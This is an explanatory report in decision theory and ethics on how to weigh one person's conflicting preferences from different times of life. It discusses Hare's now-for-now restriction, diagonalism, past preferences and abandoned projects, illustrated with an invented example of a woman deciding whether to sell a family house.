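# Combining one person's conflicting preferences from different times of life

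## Why one person can have several conflicting rankings

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person chooses among options. In the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option that best serves their values, given their beliefs. But values change over a lifetime, and the effects of some choices last longer than the values behind them. Someone who signs a binding pension contract at thirty may care about quite different things at seventy. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whether such a choice should rest on the person's values when they sign, their values when the effects arrive, the values that last longest, or a weighted mixture.

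Pettigrew came to the question through deciding whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for over a decade. A child would leave him less time with his friends, which he would mind, but he had watched other people become parents and stop minding. His shorter essay for general readers, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), adds the example of emigration, because research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

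### The basic terms

A *self*, or time-slice, is a person as they are at one time or during one period. The term doesn't imply that one human being is really several. Moreno (2025) makes the same disclaimer in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, where "self" means only a person during the time they hold one set of values.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Someone holds it at a particular time, and it may be about another time, so every preference has two dates. An example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel shows why both matter. In youth you favour an adventurous life over a quiet one, and in old age you favour the quiet one. You live adventurously while young and quietly while old. Moreno puts numbers on this, in a grid that the philosopher Krister Bykvist devised:

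| | About the adventurous youth | About the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

Suppose you are young now. The +10 is a *now-for-now* preference, one that you hold at a time about that same time. The +7 is the same kind of preference, but your old self holds it about old age, so from your present perspective it is *then-for-then*. The other two cells show attitudes held at one time about another. Your young self dislikes the quiet years to come, and your old self dislikes the adventurous years gone by. Both attitudes are *now-for-then*, since that term covers looking back as well as looking ahead.

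Each number is a *utility*, which measures how much a self values an outcome. The *strength* (or intensity) of a preference is how much a self prefers one option to another. Here it is the gap between two utilities, which is 15 in favour of adventure for the young self and 10 in favour of quiet for the old one. A *reversal* is a change after which a person ranks two options in the opposite order, as happened here between youth and old age.

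Comparing that 15 with that 10, or using strength of preference across selves in any other way, assumes that the selves' utilities share a zero and a unit. Pettigrew likens utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, so "twice as hot" means nothing, though one rise in temperature can still be twice as large as another. If two selves' utilities are on unrelated scales, their numbers can't be compared, just as readings from two thermometers with unknown markings can't be. In *Prudence*, which tries to say which act is best for a person's life as a whole, Bricker (1980) simply assumes that the zeros and units match across a life, and concedes that the air of precision is "somewhat bogus".

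Some conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves are only apparent. Bricker imagines ordering a huge dinner and wanting dessert afterwards, without realising that the meal will leave him with no appetite for it. If he wants the dessert only on condition that he still wants it when it comes, then neither his earlier nor his later self wants it served when he is full. His wish for dessert is a *preference conditional on its own persistence*.

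When the conflict is real, settling it requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that takes the preferences of several selves and returns one ranking or one choice.

### Vera's house

The running example was invented for this report. Vera must decide now, once and for all, whether to keep or sell a family house. Her preferences over the years are as follows.

| Period | What Vera wants | Strength |
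|---|---|---|
| The past 20 years | That the house be kept for good | 2 a year |
| The 2 years starting now | To be rid of it; no view about later | 9 a year |
| The 15 years after that | To have the house | 1 a year |

"A year" means for each year she holds the preference, and all the strengths are measured on the same scale. Her preferences will change in this way whatever she chooses, so if she sells, she will still spend fifteen years mildly wishing she had the house.

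Vera's three preferences differ in when she holds them and which times they concern, as well as in what they favor. The wish she held for twenty years was "for good", so it also covered the years when she would no longer feel that way. Her present wish is purely now-for-now, meaning that it concerns only the present. Her later wish, seen from today, is then-for-then, meaning that it concerns the later time at which she will hold it.

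Vera's present self says sell, and her last self says keep. Neither has a fact wrong about the house.

### Learning, impatience and a change of values

That last point matters, because people often change their minds for reasons that raise no puzzle at all. Learning something is the commonest. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, the value of an act $a$ is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each state of the world $s$ is if one does $a$:

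$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a)\; U(a \,\&\, s)$$

A ranking depends on beliefs through $P$ and on values through $U$, and a change in either can reverse it. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, give the example of a university application. Applying and getting in is worth 20, applying in vain is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. With a 40 per cent chance of admission, the expected value of applying is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so the applicant should apply. If she learns that the chance is only 30 per cent, the expected value falls to −1. If the chance stays at 40 per cent but getting in comes to be worth only 10 to her, it falls to −2. Either change makes her prefer not to apply, but only the second is a change in what she values.

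Strohmaier and Messerli call the change that comes from learning *derived* and the change in ambition *fundamental*. They define a fundamental preference as one that no further preference grounds or justifies. Information can still trigger a fundamental change. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter about the death of someone close and loses all taste for company. The change is not derived, because no fact in the letter makes parties a worse means to anything she wanted.

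Learning changes a person's beliefs over a life too, but nobody agonises over whether to act on the beliefs of their twenties or their sixties. Pettigrew's explanation is that a person's current beliefs should already take account of past and future ones. Past evidence is part of what the person now knows. Future beliefs will normally rest on more evidence, so someone certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday should normally be 70 per cent confident today. The explanation also covers exceptions, where the later belief will be worse informed. Someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now.

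Values have no such tie-breaker unless there is a fact about what is worth wanting, which later selves might know better. Some philosophers think there is. On their view, when Pettigrew's character Blandine gives up her dream of playing in a band and takes up particle physics, she changes her mind about which life is really more valuable because she has learned something. Pettigrew rejects this view as an implausibly strong objectivism about value. Even someone who accepts it would need a reason to think that Vera will be better informed about houses at the end of her life than she is today, and nothing in her case provides one.

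Impatience is different again. It concerns how much a person now cares about goods that arrive later, whatever her later self may want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual model, in which the value of a good shrinks by a constant proportion with each unit of delay:

$$v(A,t) = \frac{v(A,t_0)}{(1+r)^{\,t-t_0}}$$

Here $v(A,t_0)$ is the value of having the good $A$ at once and $r$ is the discount rate. Under this formula, someone who takes one apple today over two tomorrow must also take one apple in 50 days over two in 51, because delaying both options by 50 days divides both values by the same number. Yet many people would take the single apple today but wait the extra day for two when both dates are far off. Psychologists explain this pattern by a discount rate that declines as the delay grows. If such a person keeps discounting in the same way, she will prefer the single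 apple again when the fiftieth day arrives, even though her liking for apples has not changed.

Philosophers dispute whether impatience is rational. John Rawls held that one shouldn't care less about a part of one's life merely because of when it occurs. Derek Parfit made prominent the opposing view that later selves may be so loosely connected to the present one that discounting their preferences is no odder than discounting a stranger's. Vera's conflict would remain even if she were perfectly patient, because one self would still want to sell and another to keep.

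In a subtler case, someone's preferences change but their values don't, because different things give them what they value at different times. Pettigrew enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. If asked on Monday what he would like for Friday, he should say chocolate, because he values the pleasure of eating throughout. Similarly, someone might prefer ten pounds to ten dollars on Monday and the reverse on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, while valuing purchasing power throughout.

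The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that underlying preferences stay the same in every apparent change of taste. On their account, heroin users have a stable demand for "euphoria", which becomes harder to produce with use, and followers of fashion have a stable demand for social distinction, which last year's jacket no longer provides. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that such a model can always be built but isn't always believable. Heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin left them unchanged. Hidden commodities such as "euphoria" can also be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-restraint makes little sense without real preference change, since people who plan around their future appetites assume those appetites can change.

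The reduction seems especially strained for Vera's past preference. One could perhaps describe her present and later attitudes as differing amounts of comfort that the house provides. But her past wish that the house be kept for good, even in years when she no longer cares, is not a wish for comfort at the time.

### Changes that come anyway and changes the choice brings about

Vera's values will shift whether she keeps or sells, and Pettigrew's Fernando is in the same position. His pension scheme makes a binding offer to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. His values shift because of age, but a change in the surrounding culture or a grave medical diagnosis can have the same effect.

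Aneri's case, also Pettigrew's, is less clear-cut. She has been offered a place in police training and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. At present she values conformity somewhat more than self-direction. The conservation post leaves a little room for self-direction, though she would mostly follow protocols written by others. Police work leaves hardly any. With her current values, conservation would suit her and policing would frustrate her. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and Aneri knows that police training would probably lead her to value conformity more. Policing would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her current ones.

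Her present self therefore favours conservation, and the police officer she might become favours the police. It is harder to find something she values throughout, as one could for the man with the ice cream, because the obvious candidate is "getting what she endorses", and what she endorses changes. One could still score each moment of her career by how well it suits Aneri's values at that moment, but that is already a proposal for combining her selves. Pettigrew objects that it would oblige her to join the police for a very slightly better fit, however much her values had to change to achieve it.

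Unlike Vera, Aneri cannot list all her selves before she decides, because the self who loves police work will exist only if she joins. A preference that a person will have only if they choose a particular option is a *choice-dependent preference*. The literature has many examples. Bricker describes a would-be philosopher who would come to love rodeos if he took a job in Wyoming, and *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes an academic torn between Oxford and folk fiddling in Sweden.

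### Why "just use your present preferences" needs a defence

Vera would be applying a contested rule if she dismissed all this as overcomplicated and sold because she is the one deciding and she wants to sell. The rule gives only one of her several selves a say.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a family of views called the Present-aim Theory. In its simplest form, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. A more demanding form uses the desires she would have now if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly. The form Parfit favours also allows that some desires are irrational and others are rationally required. All three forms can take her future into account, because she can have desires about it now. Parfit describes a man in agony who can press a button that stops the pain at once but brings it back within minutes for fifty years.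 He should press it if only his feelings at this instant count, but if his present desires count, he will almost certainly not press it, because he now wants very much to avoid fifty years of suffering.

A person's present preferences can therefore protect her future self, provided they happen to be about the future. Vera has no view about her later years, so the simplest form of the theory gives no weight to the self who will live through them.

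The traditional rival, which Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, can rest on the claim that the force of a reason extends over time. On this claim, because Vera will have a reason in ten years to want the house, she has that reason now. Parfit attacks this by comparing the words "I" and "now". Believers in self-interest accept that a reason can be Vera's without being anyone else's, so he asks why it can't also be hers today without being hers in ten years. He quotes Bernard Williams in support: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now." A defender of present preferences can therefore accept both that Vera should sell today and that in three years she will have good reason to wish she had not.

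The comparison is a serious problem for anyone who gives special weight to herself but not to the present. It is much weaker against someone who thinks other people's wishes also have a claim on her, because she can use it to argue that the wishes of her past and future selves do too. Pettigrew argues similarly in the Open for Debate essay. He treats a person as a collective of selves in which the current self decides for all of them but will soon hand that power on, and he infers something like a duty to the selves whom the decision affects. Parfit's own favoured theory leaves room for a requirement to care equally about every part of one's life, though not above everything else. With that requirement added, using her present preferences no longer means that Vera should ignore the last fifteen years, even if she doesn't care about them.

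Pettigrew rejects a quicker defence, which holds that a person's present utilities already record everything she values now, including how much consideration she wants to give to her values at other times, so nothing remains to combine. He grants that this would be right if utilities only summarised a person's all-in preferences among options. But he takes them to be real states of mind from which those preferences are worked out. He therefore separates *local* values, which change over a life, from the *decision-making* values a person should use when she chooses, and this leaves open how the local values should contribute to the decision-making ones. The quicker defence would not help Vera much anyway. She has given the later years no thought, so consulting her present wants would not show her how much consideration those years deserve.

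Bricker describes a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust at a youth wasted on vain pursuits. His life went perfectly by his youthful standards but was a grave mistake by his later ones. Bricker thinks neither judgment is enough on its own. The life would have gone better if both selves had been satisfied, perhaps because the man had grown into someone who could accept his early goals. It would have gone worse if he had failed at those goals and also despised them. Bricker concludes that judging the life as a whole requires a single "timeless" ranking built from all the rankings the man held at different times, and that this ranking may not match his preferences at any of those times.

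## Counting only preferences about the time at which they are held

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a way to judge a whole life that is simpler than Bricker's timeless ranking because it leaves out many of the person's preferences. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he wrote that prudence requires a person always to have an overriding preference for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. These are preferences about the time at which they are held, however distant that time is, so what a person wants at one time for another doesn't count.

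Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, illustrates Hare's requirement with an example about smoking. He has just smoked a cigarette and knows that he will want another in an hour, but he now wants to have the will power to refuse it. The craving will be then-for-then and the wish for will power is now-for-then, so only the craving counts under the requirement. However, at seventy he will presumably want to breathe easily, and that preference will also be then-for-then, so it counts against chain-smoking.

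Hare's moral theory depended on a rule for prudence. As a preference utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. To find that act, one imagines being in each person's position, comes to want for that position what they want, and settles the conflict as if all the preferences were one's own. This turns a conflict between people into a conflict within one person, so Hare needed a rule for how one person should settle conflicts among their own preferences.

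### Whether Hare argued for the restriction

Hare mostly didn't defend the requirement, which he called a "simplifying assumption". He wanted to avoid a complication raised by the philosopher Richard Brandt, who had asked whether it matters how long someone has a desire. If it does, a sadistic wish lasting an angry hour might count only 1/720 as much as one lasting a month. The question is especially awkward for now-for-then preferences. Someone can hold a wish about 2050 for one afternoon or for thirty years, and anyone who counts the wish has to decide whether holding it longer gives it more weight. A now-for-now preference, by contrast, lasts exactly as long as the stretch of life it is about.

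Hare listed the matter as "unfinished business", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, and wrote that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences". He later said more than once that he could do without the requirement.

The restriction had some theoretical attraction because, as Hare noted, limiting which preferences count could bring his theory closer to the older utilitarianism that maximises happiness. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a limit on times wouldn't achieve this alone. The theory would also have to ignore every preference that wasn't about the person's own conscious states, and Hare was reluctant to go that far. He saw it as an advantage that his theory could respect someone's preference for an ordinary life over a machine that supplied pleasant illusions.

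Although Hare never set out a full defence, the argument that the requirement needs is easy to reconstruct:

1. What a person has prudential reason to do depends on how well each option would satisfy their preferences over their whole life.
2. A preference about the time at which the person has it counts according to its strength, whenever that time is.
3. A preference about any other time doesn't count.
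4. So the person should choose the option that best satisfies, in total, their preferences about the times at which they have them.

Someone who thinks that only present aims give reasons will reject the first premise, for the reasons Parfit gave. Hare offered some support for the second premise. He held that people who fully know what they would want in a situation now have an equally strong wish about that situation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, doubts that this holds for preferences they now judge corrupt, such as a sadist's.

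That principle does not support the third premise. Suppose the smoker vividly imagines his coming craving and so acquires a present wish to smoke when the hour is up. He now has two present wishes about the same moment, and the principle gives him no reason to discard the one he had first. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc.

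### Other reasons for leaving these preferences out

One possible defence is that a wish cannot be satisfied once it is gone, so a wish about next year that has lapsed by then would be impossible to fulfil. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, answers with Brandt's account, on which a desire is fulfilled when the desired event happens. For example, people do want to give money to Oxfam later even if they have become too selfish to want to by then, and it is clear what would fulfil that wish. A more metaphysical version of the defence holds that fulfilment is a relation between a wish and its object, and that both must exist for the relation to hold. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that such wishes would then have no real point.

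A second defence is that satisfying a preference is valuable only for the pleasure of experiencing its satisfaction, so a past self can gain nothing. But Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows that they are. That wish can be entirely about the present, so Hare's requirement counts it, whereas this defence would exclude it along with the now-for-then preferences.

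Hajdin's own proposal is more ingenious, because it tries to derive the exclusion from Hare's method itself. Hare tells us to imagine ourselves in other people's positions. Hajdin argues that this means imagining what it is like for them to have their preferences satisfied or frustrated. If a man wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts but will never find out whether they do, being him is the same either way, so his preference gives us nothing to weigh.

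Hajdin intends the account to cover now-for-then preferences too. It seems to fit Vera's past wish, because her first twenty years with the house would have felt the same even if she were going to sell it afterwards. Rønnow-Rasmussen says felt frustration matters when it occurs, but objects that this doesn't show that frustrating a desire is irrelevant when no one feels it.

Hajdin also suggests that genuine now-for-then preferences may be extremely rare, and that most preferences that look like them are misleading expressions of something else. For example, someone who says that a house must stay in the family for good may only want to feel secure in it today. That may be true of many people, but Vera's wish explicitly covered the years when she would no longer care.

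### Vera sells

The third premise removes Vera's past wish from consideration. Part of that wish was then-for-then, because it was about the twenty years themselves, but she kept the house throughout those years and nothing she does now can change that. The rest was about the years still to come, so it doesn't count.

Two preferences remain. Her present wish to be rid of the house gives 2 × 9 = 18 for selling, and her later wish to have it gives 15 × 1 = 15 for keeping, so she should sell.

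Multiplying by years assumes an answer to the question of Brandt's that Hare had put aside. Without the multiplication, the comparison is 9 against 1, and she still sells.

Her present preferences alone would have led to the same choice, but this method also counts the preferences of her last self, which were narrowly outweighed. If the mild wish for the house were going to last nineteen years, the total for keeping it would be 19 and she should keep it. Excluding her past wish also matters a great deal to the result, because counted in the same way it would have added 20 × 2 = 40 to the case for keeping the house.

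### Character, projects and funerals

Selling may well seem right for Vera, but the restriction is harder to accept when a person's wish about another time is one of their more serious ones.

Wishes about one's own character are often like this. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, says that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy and hates honesty. He thinks people typically don't make their ideals conditional on still having them later. Under Hare's requirement, such a wish has no weight, so if Bykvist foresees becoming a contented liar, he has no prudential reason to mind, apart from any trouble that lying would cause his later selves. Hare could answer that the lying is still morally wrong, but that answer doesn't help the smoker, or someone who wants to remain curious in old age and expects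 not to.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson raised a related objection in 1983. He argued that when a person expects a later preference to rest on confused or incomplete thinking, following it is the opposite of prudence. For example, a man on his way to a party knows that by midnight he will be drunk and will want to drive home. His sober preference not to drive is now-for-then, while his drunken preference to drive will be then-for-then.

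Rønnow-Rasmussen replies on Hare's behalf that Hare could discard the drunken wish as irrational before the weighing starts, since he borrowed from Brandt the idea that a preference is irrational if it would not survive full exposure to facts and logic. This works for the drunken wish, but whether a desire survives such exposure depends on who has it, because the same facts may change one person's desires and not another's. Someone about to spend years in a closed sect may expect to emerge with desires that no evidence could then change, and may see today that those desires will rest on confusion. The desires would then pass the test, yet it would still seem imprudent to plan for them.

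The restriction also gives a strange answer about long projects, even when nobody has made a mistake. Bykvist imagines an author who finishes the great work of their life and immediately falls into a coma, after which the book is published. At the time of publication, the author has no attitudes at all, and so no then-for-then preference that publication could satisfy. Under Hare's requirement, publication therefore adds nothing. Bykvist thinks it is clear that achieving a lifetime's project should count for something, even for someone who loses consciousness just before it is complete.

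Death raises the same problem as the coma, but permanently. Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions a dying person's wish to be buried in a particular place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the pharaoh Cheops, who wanted a big funeral. Neither person will have any preferences at the time of the burial, so as far as the requirement goes, Cheops has no more reason to want a royal burial than a pauper's.

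This result can be softened. Hare asked only for an *overriding* preference, so a person's other preferences could still decide matters on which the overriding one is neutral. Cheops could then order his funeral, provided that the arrangements did not inconvenience him at any time in his life. But such wishes would only break ties, and a slight inconvenience to Cheops on one afternoon would outweigh his wish about the funeral, however strong it was. Hare had some sense of the problem. When he considered excluding all preferences about things other than the person's own experiences, including burial wishes, he saw that this would leave him with a weaker argument for keeping promises to the dying.

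### Theories of welfare with a similar restriction

Hare asked what a prudent person should aim at. Some philosophers have arrived at a similar restriction by asking what makes a person's life go well. On the view associated with Chris Heathwood, a desire benefits someone only if they get what they want while they still want it. A person who longs for fame at twenty and becomes famous at fifty, long after they stopped caring, gains nothing from it. Critics of this view include Alexander Sarch and Eden Lin.

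Heathwood's condition and Hare's requirement give similar answers about most long projects. If a scholar has wanted for thirty years to see a dictionary finished and still wants it when the last volume appears, her desire is by then about the present, and both views count it. If she loses interest a month earlier, neither does. It seems odd that so much should depend on the final month. However, Heathwood's condition explains why nobody needs to satisfy a retired footballer's childhood wish to drive a fire engine.

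Bykvist defends a narrower version, which he calls *diagonalism*. The name comes from the grid for Nagel's case, where each self's attitude to its own time lies on the diagonal. According to Bykvist, only the numbers on the diagonal determine how good each period is for the person. His main reason is that a period of life can hardly be good for someone who is indifferent to it while living it. A child too young to have any opinion about adulthood also poses no problem for diagonalism, because the view doesn't count children's preferences about adulthood.

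But Bykvist doesn't extend this to whole lives. People care about how their lives unfold, and would rather have a relationship that starts poorly and ends well than the reverse. He concludes that satisfying an attitude about another time can improve a life as a whole without improving any part of it. This is how he accounts for the comatose author. He doesn't say how much weight such attitudes should get. His view therefore supports Hare less than it first appears to, because Hare's requirement is meant to guide choices about a whole life, and Bykvist thinks now-for-then preferences matter there.

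Moreno argues that diagonalism is wrong even about single periods, because the question "how good was that period?" runs two questions together. Suppose you own a watch and a ring all your life, and in youth you love the watch and dislike the ring, while in old age it is the other way round. One can ask how well your possessions suit you while you are young, which means adding up your young self's attitudes to both. One can also ask how good the ring is for you overall, which means adding up both selves' attitudes to the ring. Periods of life allow the same two questions, since a period is both a time at which you have attitudes and a thing you have attitudes about. In Nagel's case the answers come apart:

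| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Bykvist: the self's attitude to its own time | 10 | 7 |
| Moreno: how well off you are during it (all attitudes held then) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| Moreno: how good the period is for you (all attitudes about it) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |

Moreno's two measures always give the same total for the whole life, which is 9 here, but they suit different decisions. A friend who wants to be there when you are worst off should use the first, while someone deciding whether an extra period would make your life better should use the second.

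Bykvist objects to the first measure with the example of a life that plainly seems to get better. The young self dislikes its own time (−2) and looks forward to the future (+2). The old self likes its own time (+4) and looks back on the past with equal dislike (−4). Each self's attitudes sum to zero, so on this measure the person is no better off later. Moreno replies that the later period is still better *for* the person, because adding both selves' attitudes about each period gives −6 for the first and +6 for the second.

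Moreno traces any remaining sense of improvement to an ambiguity in having an attitude about another time. Say you love grapes now and know you will dislike them when you are old. You probably don't care whether your old self gets any grapes. You only want them for yourself now, so the two selves don't really disagree, and only each self's preferences about its own time matter. But if your young self does care what happens in old age, Moreno sees no reason to leave that out of how well off the young self is. She imagines the young self saying that hope for a better future made life worth living.

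That last example is not decisive, because the young self feels hope at the time, and a diagonalist could count it as part of what youth was like. The harder case for Moreno is a wish like Vera's past one, where whether it is fulfilled makes no difference to how anything felt. Unlike a taste for grapes, her wish was for the house to be kept in precisely those years when she would have stopped wanting it kept. If Moreno is right, selling now makes those twenty years go less well for her than they otherwise would have, even though she noticed nothing at the time.

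## Whether past preferences still count

If selling the house can make Vera's first twenty years go less well, she has to decide whether that should affect her choice now. If she counts her past wish in full, its 40 is added to the 15 for keeping the house, and keeping beats selling by 55 to 18. Without the past wish, selling leads by only 3, which is 7.5 per cent of 40. Vera should therefore keep the house if her past wish counts for more than 7.5 per cent of its full weight.

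How long Vera held each wish matters a great deal here. If only strength counted, she would sell, because the comparison would be 9 for selling against 2 + 1 for keeping. But the length of time she held her past wish is relevant only if a wish she has abandoned deserves some weight.

### Abandoned ambitions

Some abandoned wishes seem to deserve no weight. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen imagines having wanted, at eleven, to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller-coaster. If he will dread the ride when the day comes, it is hard to believe that going would benefit him at all. Hare's example is his own childhood wish to be an engine-driver. If someone offers him the job at eighteen, when he is a classical scholar about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, should that wish count even slightly in favour of accepting? Brandt thought it would be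 strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. As Pettigrew explains, Brandt used this point to argue against any utilitarianism that aims to satisfy desires, since such a theory seems unable to explain why deciding that way would be strange.

Both examples have features that make the old wish easy to dismiss. An eleven-year-old knows little about being fifty, and a small boy knows nothing about Greek literature. Many childhood wishes also lapse when the desire fades, because the child wanted the thing only if he would still want it later. Parfit's wish to be a poet was not conditional in this way. It was what he most wanted when he was young, but he later lost the desire. He asked whether his past desire gave him a reason to try to write poems, and it is hard to see that it gave him much of one.

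Rønnow-Rasmussen gives an example close to Vera's, in which the old wish is also the stronger one. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to oppose a sale strongly, but she recently changed her mind and now has some interest in selling. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister now to satisfy an attitude she no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that this is what troubles people about past preferences.

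He adds a more fantastic case, in which you must choose which of two worlds will continue to exist. One contains living beings who have the experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist are still there. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, a theory that counts past and present preferences equally could require you to preserve the empty world.

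If Vera kept the house, she would be in the sister's position. She would spend two years badly wanting to be rid of it, and her earlier self would feel no benefit. But these cases are mainly evidence against giving past preferences equal weight. Someone could think that Tom should sell and still count his sister's old wish at a tenth of its strength. Counting Vera's past preferences at a tenth would still mean that she should keep her house.

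### A change of heart on the deathbed

Brandt also discussed a case, which he credited to Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin, that seems to support counting past preferences. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. He has only minutes left and won't change his mind again, so if past preferences count for nothing, he should call one. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept.

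Brandt's answer was that Bill can ignore his new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if the new desire doesn't count because it is defective, and the old one doesn't count because it is past, Bill has no reason to choose either way.

Pettigrew prefers to say that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them, much as someone who cares more about health than pleasure may still reach for another chocolate. Pettigrew compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican and is so moved that she finds God. She believes she has many years to live, but a car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she calls for a priest. Few people would object to her doing so, although her atheism is in the past, just as Bill's seems to be.

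The comparison suggests that people who want Bill to refuse the priest are defending what they take to be his present values. But temptation can't explain every such case. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to understand what she used to value, so it would be odd to say that she still values it and is merely giving in to temptation. *Remaining True to Ourselves*, a paper on dementia and value change, proposes a "Revision Model" for these cases, on which a person's current values ordinarily have authority because they are her latest revision of her earlier views. If she can no longer understand her former values, she hasn't truly revised them, and they still matter to her interests to the extent that they remain relevant to her life.

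This gives a better reason than age for setting aside Parfit's wish to be a poet. He could still understand the ambition he had lost, so his later outlook could count as a revision of it. The same is presumably true of Vera, who knows why she once wanted the house kept. But on this model, her present wish has only temporary authority, because in two years she will have revised it too.

### The parallel with future preferences

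Vera now feels neither her past wish nor her later one, so if she counts the later one, she can't dismiss the past one merely because she doesn't feel it now. Bricker treats past and future desires alike when he describes a prudent person as someone who has always acted to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires.

One reply is that Vera will feel the later wish during the time it concerns. If she sells, she will spend fifteen years mildly missing the house, whereas her earlier self will never find out what she did. This difference is real, but the reply compares an earlier wish about a later time with a later wish about that same time. A past wish about the future should instead be compared with a future wish about the present. Suppose a young man expects to look back at sixty and wish that he had not spent his twenties chasing money. If that gives him a reason to live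 differently now, beyond avoiding the unpleasantness of regret, then a wish can count even though it concerns a time when he doesn't have it. It is then hard to see why only wishes about the past should count in this way.

Giving weight to neither, as Hare's requirement does, is at least consistent. Bykvist sought the same kind of even-handedness when he wrote about past preferences in 2003. He granted that satisfying every past desire seems unreasonable, especially when new desires have replaced the old ones. But he argued that preference utilitarians can avoid this without excluding past preferences *just because they are past*. He also thought the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism, since anyone who believes that happiness partly consists in achieving one's lifetime ambitions has to say what happens when those ambitions change.

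Bykvist's constraint allows a theory to exclude many past preferences, as long as it excludes them for a feature that a future preference could also have. Ignorance is one such feature, so a theory could discard the boy's wish to drive trains along with any wish he may form in ignorance at ninety. Vera's past wish is harder to exclude this way, because she was an adult who knew the house well and wanted it kept whether or not she went on caring about it.

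McKerlie's *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being* (2007) criticised Bykvist's theory as part of a wider discussion of choices that affect times when one's values will be different. He distinguished three common approaches to such choices. One can be temporally neutral and take both sets of values into account, decide by one's present values, or judge what happens at each time by the values one will have then. He objected that all three treat the problem as a search for the right attitude towards time.

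Bykvist (2007), in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’*, agreed with most of this, in particular McKerlie's criticisms of the present-aim theory and of what Bykvist called the prudential view. Bykvist conceded some of the difficulties McKerlie had raised for Bykvist's own theory, clarified other parts of it, and asked whether McKerlie's alternative did any better. Their agreement is the useful part for Vera, since neither would let her sell simply because she wants to today.

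### Projects that an earlier self began

The would-be poet and the roller-coaster child wanted something, but the examples don't mention any work they did to get it. The distinction between wanting something and working for it is central to Dale Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018). Dorsey thinks we can benefit our past selves, and that prudence has no single rule for every kind of good. He argues that it is reasonable to care more about the present and future than about the past for some goods, but not for long-term projects.

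Dorsey's argument, as Kauppinen sets it out, begins with the fact that most projects need the cooperation of several selves. Someone who starts knitting a sweater today relies on a later self to finish it, and expects that self to take account of the work already done. But she is also the later self of someone who started other projects. If she gives those projects no weight, she expects cooperation that she refuses to provide. Dorsey calls this combination "normatively unsavory". It is like expecting someone to return a favour while refusing to return the same favour to somebody else.

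Kauppinen objects that Dorsey needs a person's past and present selves to be both separate and the same. If they are distinct enough to have expectations of each other, a person who ignores her past projects may wrong somebody, but she doesn't fail to give *herself* what she owes herself. If they are one person at different times, the earlier projects are her own, and we don't need a bargain between selves to explain why they matter to her.

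The second half of this dilemma seems hasty. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, though the pain is theirs either way. So the fact that a project was mine doesn't show that I should still care about it. But Kauppinen also explains how a present choice can make one's past go better.

Kauppinen's explanation starts from the *sunk cost fallacy*, the mistake of continuing with something just because one has already spent money or effort on it. Suppose you paid $120 for a concert and someone then gives you a free ticket to a better one on the same night. Going to the worse concert won't recover the money. He defines a past investment as sunk if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. He thinks many past efforts aren't sunk, because later events can change what earlier ones amounted to. Nobody in 1618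 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, since that depended on the next thirty years. Similarly, whether years of work contributed to anything may depend on what you do next.

Kauppinen holds that people benefit when their actions contribute to worthwhile aims, and that success matters more the more effort and skill they put in. One of his examples is Kathy, a biologist who has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a cattle feed that harms the animals. The company that sells it offers her a splendid laboratory, but if she accepts, she must give up her advocacy and the company will soon reverse everything she achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse, in addition to any moral one, even if a pill would make her forget the campaign.

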